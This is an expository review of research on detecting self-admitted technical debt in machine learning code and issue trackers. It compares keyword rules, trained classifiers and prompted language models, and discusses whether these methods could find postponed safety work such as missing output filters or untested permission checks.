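# Detecting deferred safety work in machine learning codebases and issue trackers

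## What self-admitted technical debt is and what counts as deferred safety work

Self-admitted technical debt is unfinished or makeshift work in software that its developers have acknowledged in writing. The acknowledgement is usually a short comment beside the code, often starting with "TODO" or "FIXME", but it can also appear in the project's other records. Most open-source projects have a public repository, which stores the code and its past versions, and a public issue tracker, which lists reported bugs, requests and tasks. Since 2014, software researchers have searched these records for such notes to learn what developers put off and for how long.

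Developers of machine learning projects also leave written records of work they have put off. Some of this work concerns safety, such as filtering a chatbot's output or testing whether a program stays within its permissions. Whether existing methods can find this deferred safety work depends on what counts as an admission and what counts as safety.

### From a metaphor to a body of data

The debt metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who described in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992) how his team built a program for managers of short-term securities. The team grew it from a working prototype and rewrote the mature sections many times. Cunningham wrote that shipping first-time code "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, and all the time spent working with not-quite-right code is the interest. He had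 in mind code that worked and satisfied the customer but burdened the programmers who had to change it later. A missing safeguard can also harm people outside the project.

In 2015 Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google extended the idea in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus others of their own, which are harder to spot because they arise at the level of the whole system. For example, an engineer may manually set the score above which a filter marks an email as spam. When the model updates on new data, the old threshold may no longer be valid, even though nobody has changed that line of code.

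Several of the remedies they recommended look like safety measures. They called for live monitoring, tests of incoming data, and "action limits", which cap what a system may do and alert a person when it reaches the cap. They were concerned with reliability and maintenance costs, but a team that postpones an action limit on an automated bidding system has also postponed a safeguard, even if the team doesn't call it one.

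In 2014, Potdar and Shihab introduced the term "self-admitted technical debt" (SATD) for debt that developers take on knowingly and acknowledge in writing. Shortcuts that developers take without noticing are still technical debt, but they aren't self-admitted. Potdar and Shihab extracted 101,762 comments from four large open-source systems and read through them by hand. *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019) reports that they identified 62 recurring patterns, including "hack", "probably a bug" and "hope everything will work", and found admissions in up to 31% of files.

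### What an admission looks like

Research on self-admitted technical debt began with code comments and later expanded to other sources. *Automatic Identification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt from Four Different Sources* (Li, Soliman and Avgeriou, 2022) collected admissions from 103 Apache open-source projects.

A code comment is a remark that the computer ignores. In Superset, a developer left one that reads "Need better logic for this". An issue in the tracker of the machine learning framework MXNet reads "the api docs are missing from our website". A pull request proposes a change to the code and collects reviewers' remarks on it. In one for Samza, a developer wrote "Union is not supported yet" and expected to add it soon.

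The last place developers record technical debt is the commit message, the short description attached to a saved change. These messages typically describe debt that has been resolved. For example, "Improvement of error messages when compiling the schema", from the Camel project, records the fix for a debt that an earlier issue had reported. Li and colleagues read a sample of debt-related items by hand and found that 66% of those in pull requests reported open debt. Of those in commit messages, 2% reported open debt and 88% recorded debt that someone had just resolved. They knew of no tool that could automatically distinguish open debt from resolved debt, so a search of commit messages for postponed safety work would mostly return finished work.

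The Superset comment also shows that a single note may contain little information. Developers had discussed the logic in a pull request, decided not to fix it at once, and left a five-word comment in the code. Someone who finds only the comment cannot tell which logic needs improving, or why.

### Deferred safety work

Deferred safety work is a safeguard, safety evaluation or hazard fix that a project needs but has postponed, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A safety admission is a written note that acknowledges such work. A note can remain after the work it describes is no longer pending, and most deferred safety work may never be recorded in one.

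We can divide deferred safety work by how much anyone knows about it. Developers have admitted some of it in writing, as in this invented comment above a chatbot's reply function: "TODO: block self-harm instructions".

Other work is missing without anyone having admitted it, but the gap is visible to someone who inspects the repository. For example, an agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) may ship with a tool that deletes files but no test of that tool, and no comment or issue that mentions the missing test. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examines the repository files of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub).

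The definition also covers needs that nobody has recognised. Sculley and colleagues described two investment companies whose stock-market models affect each other through the market, so that a bug in one changes the bidding of the other. The problem may leave no trace in either company's repository. Calling the missing safeguard "postponed" stretches the word, since nobody decided to put it off, but it fits the definition because the system runs without something it needs.

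Text mining can find deferred work only where developers have admitted it in writing, and it can't reach all of those admissions. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 101 developers which found that some record debt in private documents. A public repository with no safety admissions may therefore belong to a careful team, one that records its safety concerns internally, or one that never had any safety concerns.

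The word "needs" also implies a judgement. A developer who admits a gap has at least begun to make that judgement, but for an unadmitted gap the researcher has to apply an outside standard, and standards for agents are underdeveloped. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), most existing benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing systems, specify no verifiable security or safety requirement. Two competent reviewers could look at the same untested tool and disagree about whether it needs a test.

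### Bugs, requests, security flaws and safety admissions

Pepe, Zampetti and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems*, distinguish admitted debt from bugs by intention. Admitted debt is a choice the developer knew was second-best, while a bug is an unintended error that testing, monitoring or users reveal. A bug becomes debt once a team knows about it and leaves it in place. The scheme that Li and colleagues used has a category for such bugs, "uncorrected known defects".

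A feature request is for something the software does not yet do, and it counts as deferred work only if the project needs the feature. A security flaw is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and it may or may not make the model's own behaviour dangerous.

A workable test for a safety admission is whether the note acknowledges undone work that would prevent, detect or limit harm from what the system does. Whether the work would do so depends heavily on context, as some invented notes show.

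- **"TODO: filter the output."** If the filter would strip stray formatting from a summary, this is ordinary debt. If it would stop a public chatbot from giving out instructions for self-harm, it is a safety admission. A user who opens an issue asking for a profanity filter has made a feature request, and it stays one until the maintainers agree that the project needs the filter and put it off. A filter that exists but fails on some inputs has a bug.
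- **"Add per-class recall."** This asks for a quality metric, here the share of each kind of object that a vision model finds. In a program that sorts holiday photographs, the gap is a missing convenience. In one that detects pedestrians for a car, the same words describe a missing safety evaluation.
- **"Haven't tested the read-only flag."** The flag is a permission that should stop an agent's tool from changing files, which makes it a guardrail, a mechanism that checks or limits what a model receives, outputs or does. The missing test is deferred safety work even if the flag turns out to work perfectly. The note is a security admission too if an attacker could steer the agent into writing where it should not, and nothing forces a choice between the labels.

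Real category names can also leave unclear whether the debt could harm anyone. The taxonomy by Pepe and colleagues includes "Inappropriate Model Output Tests" and "Inappropriate Output Postprocessing", which sound like safety matters. The file path for the first category's example leads to image-generation code, and the path for the second leads to a script that exports a model for deployment.

A search for the word "safe" will also return many results unrelated to harm from a model. Li and colleagues found that "not thread-safe" and "not safe" are among the phrases most typical of unfinished requirements. Code is thread-safe when several processes can use it at once without corrupting each other's data.

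Separating safety issues from other reports takes work at scale. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues to study safety failures of AI coding agents. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates by vote. Human reviewers confirmed 547 and discarded the rest, which included setup errors, functional bugs without operational impact, and feature requests framed as safety concerns. The confirmed issues are reports of failures, which count as deferred work only when someone knows the remedy is missing and leaves it for later.

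### The measures

A detector can miss admissions or wrongly flag other notes, and a single accuracy figure can hide both kinds of mistake. Li and colleagues illustrate this with 100 items, of which 15 are admissions. A useless detector that flags nothing is right 85% of the time. Another detector correctly flags 10 of the admissions and correctly leaves 70 of the other 85 items unflagged. It is right only 80% of the time, but it is clearly the better tool. The usual measures distinguish between the two.

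*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are correct. The better detector flagged 25 items, of which 10 were correct, so its precision is 40%.

*Recall* is the share of correct items that the detector flagged. It found 10 of the 15 admissions, so its recall is 67%.

The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays close to the lower of the two. Here it is 2 × 0.40 × 0.67 / (0.40 + 0.67), or 0.50. The detector that flags nothing scores 0.

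Precision is easier to check than recall because it only requires reading the comments the detector flagged. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) read 377 flagged comments from projects built on large language models and judged 166 to be false alarms, a precision of 56%. Measuring recall requires also reading many comments the detector did not flag.

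The *base rate* is the share of all the items searched that are the thing sought, which is 15% in the example. When the base rate falls, precision falls too, even if the detector is just as likely to err on each kind of comment. Suppose the same detector is run on 1,000 comments, of which 40 are admissions. It will find about 27 of them and raise about 169 false alarms, so its precision drops from 40% to 14%. A base rate of 4% is realistic, since the detector that Selvanayagam and colleagues used flagged about that share of comments in machine learning code, false alarms included. Safety admissions must be rarer than admissions in general. If one comment in 1,000 were a safety admission, the detector would raise about 176 false alarms and find at most one safety admission.

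*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two people who label the same items agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two labellers each mark 10 notes out of 100 as safety admissions, and 5 of those notes are marked by both. They agree on 90 notes, including the 85 that neither marked, but chance would produce agreement on 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

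A detector learns from human labels, so its score means little if the labellers cannot agree. Li and colleagues reached a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.74 when they sorted commit messages and pull request remarks into types of debt. In *Reading Between the Code Lines*, Díaz Ferreyra, Mock and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether each of 361 admissions containing a security keyword could indicate a security flaw. Two labellers with experience in software security reached only 0.34, and after discussion they kept 135 of the admissions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the keyword search had already removed many of the easy cases. Still, safety has a looser vocabulary than security, so there is little reason to expect labellers to find it easier.

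### The kinds of evidence available

Nobody appears to have published a search of machine learning repositories for safety admissions, so the evidence has to come from related work. Evaluations of existing detectors can show how well software finds admitted debt of any kind. Studies of comments and issue trackers in machine learning projects can show whether developers admit to deferring safety work, and in what words. Research on security admissions is the closest test of the same idea, and researchers there can check the admissions against a public catalogue of weaknesses. Evidence of gaps that nobody wrote down comes from people who inspected the projects directly.

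Testing whether admissions predict later defects and vulnerabilities requires a different kind of study, which tracks code with and without admissions and counts the problems that appear. Incident records can show that postponed work was sometimes documented before something went wrong, but not how often, because they omit notes that were not followed by an incident. Whether "debt" is the right word for postponed work is partly a conceptual question, which depends on who bears the consequences when the work stays undone.

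## How detectors find admitted debt and how accurate they are

A detector takes a piece of text, usually one code comment, and labels it as admitted debt or not. Since 2014 researchers have built detectors from lists of phrases, statistical classifiers, neural networks and large language models. The newer methods use more of a comment's meaning, but accuracy has not risen steadily. On unfamiliar code, a rule that looks for four words can still be more accurate than a large language model.

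### Phrases and tags

Potdar and Shihab's 62 patterns work as a detector without any training. A program flags any comment that contains one of the phrases, such as "ugly" or "give up". In *MAT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran the patterns on comments from ten open-source Java projects that other researchers had labelled by hand. Precision averaged 73% across the projects, but recall averaged only 7%. Developers can express the same thought in too many ways for a fixed list to cover. For example, the pattern "remove this code" doesn't match a comment that begins "todo remove this old implementation".

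Guo and colleagues' method instead looks for just four tags: TODO, FIXME, HACK and XXX. Programmers have used these as reminders for years, and some code editors collect the tagged comments into a task list. The program splits a comment into words, reduces each word to its stem, and flags the comment if any word starts or ends with a tag, so it also catches typos like "pleasefixme". Precision averaged 89% and recall 65%, with an F1 score of 0.72. This method doesn't need labelled examples either, except to measure how well it works.

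Its recall depends heavily on a project's commenting habits. Recall was 93% in ArgoUML, a program for drawing software diagrams, and 21% in the text editor jEdit, whose developers often wrote "Note" instead. When Guo and colleagues added "Note" to the list for jEdit, recall rose to 44% but precision fell from 85% to 68%.

The tags also produce false alarms. ArgoUML has a feature that manages to-do items, so the rule flags "Copy the todo items after the model", which describes what the code does. It also flags empty TODO comments that an editor inserted automatically. It misses admissions without a tag, such as "this part sucks" or "Not implemented".

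### Classifiers that learn from labelled comments

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples which words indicate debt. Maldonado, Shihab and Tsantalis (2017) used a maximum entropy classifier, which gives each word or short phrase a weight for each label, adds up the weights in a comment and chooses the label with the highest probability. People had read and labeled the comments from the ten Java projects. To test the classifier on one project, the researchers trained it on the other nine. A review by Melin and Eisty (2024), *Exploring the Advances in Using Machine Learning to Identify Technical Debt*, reports F1 scores of 0.62 for design debt (poorly structured code) and 0.40 for requirement debt (unfinished functions). Guo and colleagues rebuilt the classifier for the simpler question of whether a comment admits any debt, and it scored 0.65.

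Huang and colleagues (2018) trained a separate classifier on each project and combined the classifiers' votes to label each new comment. Each classifier uses only the tenth of the words that best separate admissions from other comments, and predicts the more likely label from how often those words appear in each group. The method scored 0.70 in the test by Guo and colleagues. In 2018, Liu and colleagues released SATD Detector, a tool based on similar text mining.

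Much of what these classifiers learn is the tags. The maximum entropy classifier found 2,056 admissions across the ten projects, and both the voting classifier and the tag rule also found 1,716 of them. Still, when Guo and colleagues applied the tag rule first and then the voting classifier to what remained, average recall rose from 65% to 72%, though precision was somewhat lower than with the tags alone.

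Neural networks handle differences in wording better. Ren and colleagues represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. They then trained a convolutional network to recognise combinations of neighbouring words that indicate admitted debt. The network reached 79% precision and 76% recall on the ten projects, with an F1 score of 0.76.

BERT, a language model from Google, represents each word with numbers that also depend on the rest of the sentence. It is first trained on a large amount of English text. Researchers then fine-tune it by adding a small output layer and continuing the training on labelled code comments. The detector picks the label with the highest probability from the output layer. Melin and Eisty list an F1 score of 0.87 for BERT and 0.86 for two of its variants, the highest in their review, and recommend that future work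 concentrate on such models. However, the scores come from different papers with different test data, so small gaps between them mean little. Detectors for issues and pull requests work in much the same way, but their scores in the review are lower.

All these classifiers need plenty of labelled text. When Guo and colleagues trained on one project instead of nine, the convolutional network's recall fell from 76% to 49%, the voting classifier's precision fell from 76% to 42%, and every trained method had a lower F1 score than the tag rule. A detector for safety admissions would initially face a similar shortage, since nobody has yet labelled a large collection of such admissions.

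### Large language models

Researchers can fine-tune a large language model, such as BERT, on labelled comments, or prompt one with a description of the task and possibly a few examples. Sheikhaei and colleagues (2024) did both and achieved higher accuracy than older machine-learning methods, according to *How Far Have LLMs Come Toward Automated SATD Taxonomy Construction?* (2025). *Multi-Artifact Analysis of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (Melin, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent fine-tuned models reach F1 scores in the mid-0.80s on code comments.

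Prompted models have done worse on less familiar material. *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (Islam, Opu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on comments in test code, the part of a project that checks whether the rest works. A postponed test can be deferred safety work. One of the researchers, a software engineer with more than ten years' experience, spent about 165 hours labelling 50,000 comments. After the team removed one unusual project and the comments that were not in English, 47,994 remained, of which 615 (1.28%) admitted debt. A colleague independently labelled a sample of 619, and the agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.95.

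The prompt for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models contained a role for the model, an explanation of the task, the required answer format, and zero, two or four labelled examples, followed by the comment to judge. GPT-5 did best with two examples. It found 93% of the admissions, but only 34% of the comments it flagged contained one. Gemini 2.5 Flash found all of the admissions, but its precision was 17%.

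Islam and colleagues read a sample of GPT-5's false alarms and found many ordinary comments that sounded like admissions of unfinished work. "Finish pending tasks", for example, describes what the next line of code does. GPT-5 also misclassified a comment about a test waiting a second "to avoid flakiness" as describing a makeshift fix.

Flan-T5, an older family of open models, made the opposite mistake and missed much of the admitted debt. Its best result, 99% precision and 52% recall, came from a version with a prompt that listed the four tags. At those figures, the model did little more than the tag rule. Without a list of keywords in the prompt, the same version found almost nothing.

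The table compares these results with the earlier ones from Guo and colleagues. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1 score. The classifiers in the right-hand column had so far been trained only on ordinary code, not test code.

| Method | Ten Java projects | Java test code |
|---|---|---|
| 62 phrases | 0.73, 0.07, 0.13 | 0.80, 0.03, 0.06 |
| Four tags | 0.89, 0.65, 0.72 | 0.95, 0.61, 0.75 |
| Maximum entropy classifier | 0.68, 0.64, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.54, 0.53 |
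| Voting classifier | 0.76, 0.66, 0.70 | 0.09, 0.56, 0.15 |
| Convolutional network | 0.79, 0.76, 0.76 | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | – | 0.83, 0.63, 0.71 |
| Flan-T5-XL, tags in prompt | – | 0.99, 0.52, 0.68 |
| GPT-5, two examples | – | 0.34, 0.93, 0.49 |

Stronger language models have come out since this test and may well make fewer of these mistakes. The mistakes are also partly due to the short prompt, which doesn't specify how much regret or incompleteness counts as debt. Islam and colleagues gave the model only the comment, and suggest adding the surrounding code. That would probably help with a comment like "Finish pending tasks", which is ambiguous only on its own.

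### Why a benchmark score does not carry over

The voting classifier's F1 score fell from 0.70 on ordinary code to 0.15 on test code, partly because of how researchers prepared the original data. Before labelling the ten Java projects, Maldonado and colleagues removed licence notices, disabled code, automatically generated comments and most formal documentation. This cut 259,229 comments to 37,056, of which 7.6% admitted debt. If the filter removed no admissions of debt, these made up about 1.1% of the original comments. On the less heavily filtered test code, the classifier flagged copyright notices and documentation with authors' names, kinds of comment that the filter had kept out of its training data.

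One of the filter's rules may also have made tags look better at finding admitted debt than they are. The rule removed formal documentation comments unless they contained a tag such as TODO, so any untagged admission in those comments never counted as a miss.

Vocabulary also differs between kinds of code. In test code, developers often admit debt with words like "disabled" or "skip", as in "Disabled until replace supports external destinations". The tag rule misses this comment, although it records a postponed test. Safety work has its own vocabulary, and we have no reason to expect a detector trained on database tools and text editors to recognize it.

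Retraining a detector on the new material can improve its performance, but doesn't always. When Islam and colleagues retrained two classifiers on test code, the maximum entropy classifier's F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but the fine-tuned BERT model's fell from 0.71 to 0.56, probably because the new training set was smaller and less varied than the original.

Copied text can also distort a benchmark. In the test-code sample, 409 of the first 1,024 admissions came from a single project full of automatically generated code, so Islam and colleagues removed that project. Of the remaining comments, 15,439 were duplicates. If copies of a comment are in both the training set and the test set, a classifier can score well by memorising it. To guard against this, Islam and colleagues kept each project entirely in one set and repeated the tests without duplicates. In the repeated tests, the tag rule's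 F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.70. The rule isn't trained, so the drop means that repeated comments were easier than average to catch.

A published accuracy score can't replace checking a detector's results by hand in the repositories someone wants to search. When Selvanayagam and colleagues did a hand check, they found that 44% of their flagged comments were false alarms.

### Rare types of debt

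Accuracy also falls when a detector has to identify the type of admitted debt, because some types are rare. The standard set of labelled Java comments contains 2,703 examples of code or design debt, 757 of requirement debt, 85 of test debt and only 54 of documentation debt. More than 58,000 other comments contain no admitted debt. A classifier trained on so few examples of a type can do well on average while missing nearly every comment of that type.

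*Deep Learning and Data Augmentation for Detecting Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi, 2024) describes a two-step method. A neural network first identifies texts that admit debt, and a fine-tuned BERT model then classifies the debt by type. On code comments, BERT scored 0.89 for code or design debt, 0.67 for documentation debt, 0.64 for test debt and 0.43 for requirement debt. On pull requests, which supplied only 20 examples of requirement debt, it scored zero for that type.

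To balance the categories, they used data augmentation (making new training examples from existing ones). They asked ChatGPT to paraphrase the rare examples without changing the meaning. This increased the commit messages about requirement debt from 27 to 513, close to the 522 about code or design debt. With the added examples, scores on code comments rose from 0.43 to 0.80 for requirement debt and to 0.93 for both test and documentation debt.

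These gains call for some caution. Sutoyo and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing, which is only about five of the 54 documentation comments, so one or two different answers would change the score noticeably. Paraphrasing also adds new wording but no new kinds of problem. A language model could produce fifty variants of the comment "TODO: block self-harm instructions", but none of them would train a classifier to recognise an untested permission check.

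### Training a detector for a new category

Researchers have already tried to add specialised categories, which gives some idea of what a safety detector would involve. In 2020, Liu and colleagues identified one such category, algorithm debt, in the comments of seven deep learning frameworks, the software libraries for building neural networks. A comment in the framework Caffe reads, "Is there a faster way to do pooling in the channel-first case?" The code works, but the programmer suspects that a better method exists and has put off looking for it.

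*Automated Detection of Algorithm Debt in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a labelled set of 15,719 admissions, of which 935 are examples of algorithm debt. Labellers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.85. The best earlier detector of algorithm debt had an F1 score of only 0.31. It was RoBERTa, a BERT variant, which Sharma and colleagues trained on software written in R. For detecting debt of any type, Melin and Eisty list a score of 0.86 for RoBERTa.

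To improve on this, Simon and colleagues planned to compare several ways of turning comments into numbers, add terms that indicate algorithm debt, and measure each classifier against random guessing. Their training data consists entirely of admissions, so the classifier would sort debt that another detector had already found. Both steps would miss some debt. If the first finds 76% of the admissions and the second recognises 60% of those in the new category, together they find about 46% of that category.

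The definition of algorithm debt has also shifted. It first meant poorly implemented algorithm logic that hurts performance. Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies in *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* and widened the definition to include limited scalability and model degradation. They argue that earlier researchers had often classified such cases as model debt or data debt. They also exclude slow code if its developers did not know it was slow when they wrote it. These decisions change which comments count as algorithm debt, so a detector trained under one definition could lose accuracy under another even if the code stays the same. A definition of safety debt would probably shift more, because "safety" is a broader term than "algorithm".

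Scientific debt is a closer parallel to deferred safety work, because it concerns the consequences of the software and not just its upkeep. It consists of shortcuts that could make a program's scientific results wrong, such as a physical assumption nobody has verified. Melin and colleagues tested whether a detector of ordinary debt would pick it up. They fine-tuned BERT on the usual types of debt and then gave it 1,109 examples of scientific debt. It labelled 751 of them, or 68%, as no debt. (The paper gives 74.4%, but its total is 100 too low.) Two of the three missed comments they quote contain the word "todo", so the simple tag rule would have caught them.

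To collect examples of scientific debt, Melin and colleagues started with 1,301 comments that an earlier researcher had labelled as such, and kept the 398 that met a stricter definition. They then searched nine more projects for suggestive keywords, labelled the results by hand and trained a model on them. They used the model to find further candidates, checked these and added them to the training set, then trained it again. After about ten rounds they had 664 more examples.

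A safety project would probably also have to start from keywords, since random sampling would be too slow. If one comment in 1,000 were a safety admission, finding 1,000 examples at random would mean reading a million comments, which would take about 3,300 hours at the pace of the engineer who labelled the test-code comments. But with a keyword start, the model may never propose an admission worded unlike anything in the original search.

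The final detector had an F1 score of 0.64 for scientific debt, compared with an average of 0.83 over all categories. Its precision for scientific debt was 74% and its recall was 56%. Seven experienced practitioners agreed with the labels 79% of the time and were unsure about the rest.

Melin and colleagues then ran the detector on 23 other scientific projects, where it flagged 743 of 436,028 comments, or 0.17%, as scientific debt. This percentage may not be a good measure of how common such debt is. On the benchmark, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.19% of the texts that were not scientific debt. At that rate, it would have raised about 800 false alarms in the new comments, more than the number it flagged in total. The false-alarm rate on the new comments must have been lower, but the paper reports no hand check of the 743, so the number of real cases among them is unknown.

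### What rarity would do to a search for safety admissions

The same arithmetic applies to safety admissions. Nobody knows how common they are, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose there are 502,592 comments, a little more than in the search for scientific debt, and one in 1,000 is a safety admission. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the admissions and wrongly flags 1% of the other comments.

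There would be about 503 safety admissions, and the detector would find 402 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 502,089 comments, which is about 5,021. Only 402 of the 5,423 flagged comments would be correct, a precision of 7.4%. The general formula is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

The assumed error rates are not pessimistic. When Guo and colleagues ran the tag rule on the ten Java projects, it found 76% of the pooled admissions and wrongly flagged just under 1% of the other comments. These figures are for debt in general, which is easier to recognise than safety debt. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the test-code comments that admitted no debt.

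Even a perfect detector of ordinary debt would have low precision for deferred safety work. If 1.28% of the comments admitted some kind of debt, as in the test-code sample, it would flag about 6,430 of them. At most 503 would concern safety, for a precision of at most about 8%. The rest would be false alarms for this search, even though they genuinely admit other debt, such as slow code or a missing manual page.

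Searching only the files where safety admissions are more common would raise the detector's precision. If someone searched only files that handle output filters, permissions or model evaluations, and one comment in 50 there admitted to deferred safety work, the same detector's precision would be 62%. This search would miss any admissions in other parts of the code.

The other option is a second screening, in which a person or a language model reads the 5,423 flagged comments and discards the false alarms. Suppose the screener keeps 90% of the real safety admissions, or 362. For half of the final list to be correct, the screener would have to reject about 93% of the false alarms. For 80% to be correct, it would have to reject 98%. Either way, the whole search would find 72% of the safety admissions, because screening can't recover the 101 that the detector missed.

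A language model might be able to filter the 5,423 flagged comments, but its accuracy on this task would need a separate test. If GPT-5 performed as it did on test code, where it kept 93% of the correct comments and 2.6% of the others, the final list would have a precision of about 74%. But most comments in the test-code sample were easy to reject because they looked nothing like an admission. Most of the flagged comments would look like admissions, and many would be real admissions of ordinary debt. The model would have to judge whether the missing work could prevent harm, which often depends on code outside the comment.

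Reading the flagged comments would take one person 18 hours at the test-code engineer's pace of about 12 seconds each, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for the whole collection. Judging safety takes longer because the reader has to open the code and work out what the system does. At five minutes per comment, it would take about 450 hours. A second reader would also have to check a sample, and the two might agree as poorly as the people who labelled security admissions with Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues.

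Finding out how many safety admissions the detector missed would be even harder. In this example, the 101 it missed are among roughly 497,000 unflagged comments, so someone who read 5,000 of those comments at random would expect to find about one.

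## What comment-mining studies found in machine learning code

Since 2022, researchers have read at least 2,674 flagged comments from machine learning projects and sorted them into types of technical debt. None of their taxonomies has a type for safety work. The researchers chose their categories to study maintenance, so safety admissions may be in the data under other names. The closest figures to a direct measure are from Selvanayagam and colleagues, who found 4% of admitted debt in code for alignment and 8% in code for evaluation, each representing fewer than 20 comments.

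### How much debt developers admit

*An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) compared 318 machine learning projects with 318 other projects, all written in Python, using data from 2015 to 2021. The machine learning projects covered areas such as image processing, language, audio and self-driving cars. The share of comments in which developers admitted technical debt was about twice as high in the machine learning projects, mainly because their developers experimented a lot and often replaced code.

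Selvanayagam and colleagues repeated the comparison with 159 machine learning projects and 159 ordinary ones. They also added 159 projects built on large language models (LLMs), which they found by searching GitHub for terms such as "chatbot", "langchain" and "agent". These LLM projects began after November 2022, and data collection ended in November 2025. Of the LLM projects, 101 are tools and infrastructure for other developers, and 58 are applications for end users.

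The detector flagged 3.95% of comments in the LLM projects (19,875 of 502,592), 4.10% in the machine learning projects and 3.23% in the ordinary ones. The rate in the machine learning projects was 1.27 times the rate in the ordinary ones.

Even this smaller gap is uncertain, because the percentages include false alarms. Only 56% of the flags the researchers checked in the LLM projects were correct, so the true share of admissions there is closer to 2.2%. They report no such check for the other projects. If 56% of the flags were correct in machine learning code and 71% in ordinary code, both would have an admission rate of about 2.3%.

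In *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2022) ran an automated detector on 1,255 comments from machine learning code. Its precision was 83%, but it flagged only about 23 comments. Reading all 1,255 by hand, they found 35 (2.8%) that admitted technical debt.

In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) found a similar rate in Python files that use LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, or models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Cohere. They removed duplicates and other uninformative comments, then flagged 6,042 of the remaining 340,840, or 1.8%. Developers seem to admit some kind of debt in roughly two or three of every hundred comments, whether their project trains models or only calls them.

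### Where the taxonomies would put safety work

The invented comment "TODO: block self-harm instructions" would fall into a different category in each taxonomy, and none of those categories would show that it concerns safety.

OBrien and colleagues labelled 856 comments from 2,641 projects. They gave most comments one of six general types, and also gave many one or more of 23 types specific to machine learning. The self-harm comment would probably count as requirement debt, the largest general type, with 321 of 789 labels. This type covers unfinished or missing functions. Security appears once in its definition, in a list with speed and memory use, but harm doesn't appear. A missing safety test would go under test debt, which covers testing and monitoring and had 84 labels.

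The 23 specific types include several that involve evaluation. The comment "TODO: Model Precision", which asks for a new metric, is an example of poor model interpretability, while "TODO: compare the performance!" belongs to prediction quality. Machine learning reliability covers measures to make models robust, such as "TODO: extract an eval func more robustly". Prediction quality and reliability together received only 11 of the 556 specific labels. To count postponed safety evaluations, a researcher would have to collect evaluation comments from several types and then pick out the ones that concern harm.

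Bhatia and colleagues added two categories, configuration debt and inadequate testing, to an older taxonomy of ordinary software debt. Inadequate testing could include a postponed safety evaluation, but it also includes any other missing test.

The taxonomy by Pepe and colleagues has 41 types, but it would be less likely to include the self-harm comment. They chose 100 popular deep learning projects and searched only the files that import TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two main frameworks. A filter might be in a file that handles web requests and imports neither. The search found 1,306 tagged comments in 54 projects, and four researchers classified a sample of 443. They excluded any debt that could occur in ordinary software and built the taxonomy from the rest, so they would have left out a missing permission check even if they had found one.

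The example comments for "Inappropriate Model Output Tests" and "Inappropriate Output Postprocessing" are about missing functionality, not harm. One is about code that can't handle more than one output from the model, and the other is about missing code that should pass the output to the next step. In another type, "Mixed-Up Training/Eval Mode", eval mode is a setting that turns off dropout (a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network), not an evaluation of the model. A keyword search for "eval" would return many comments about this setting.

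The last two rounds of labelling covered 163 comments and revealed only two new types, both in the first of those rounds. Labelling more comments of the same kind would probably add little to the taxonomy, though a rare type could still be missing.

Recupito, De Martino and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, traced the history of 185 comments in 40 projects that admitted technical debt specific to deep learning. Of these, 52 were about model design, 45 were about data, and only one was about inference, the stage at which a trained model produces outputs for users. Inference includes prompts and output processing, so a comment about a guardrail on a chatbot's replies would fall in that category.

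Comments in applications that call an existing model probably mention prompts and outputs more often. Aljohani and Do labelled 998 comments from such code and found 181 that were specific to LLMs. Of those, 66 were about prompts, 45 about settings such as temperature, 43 about frameworks such as LangChain, 21 about cost, and 6 about fine-tuning or learning from examples.

The self-harm comment could count as prompt debt if the developer meant to put the block in the prompt. The prompt comments Aljohani and Do quote are about length, templates and output format, as in "Turn response to JSON". The researchers drew their categories partly from the model companies' documentation and earlier research on developers' difficulties, and did not set out to look for safety. Any note about a separate moderation filter would probably be among the 817 comments they did not class as specific to LLMs.

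Selvanayagam and colleagues extended the categories that Bhatia and colleagues had used. They added three types for LLM projects:

- **Model-stack workarounds** make up for missing or faulty outside software, as in "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". A tokenizer splits text into the units that a model processes.
- **Model dependency debt** is waiting for someone else's update, as in "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", which refers to a software library.
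- **Performance optimization debt** is postponed work to make better use of hardware.

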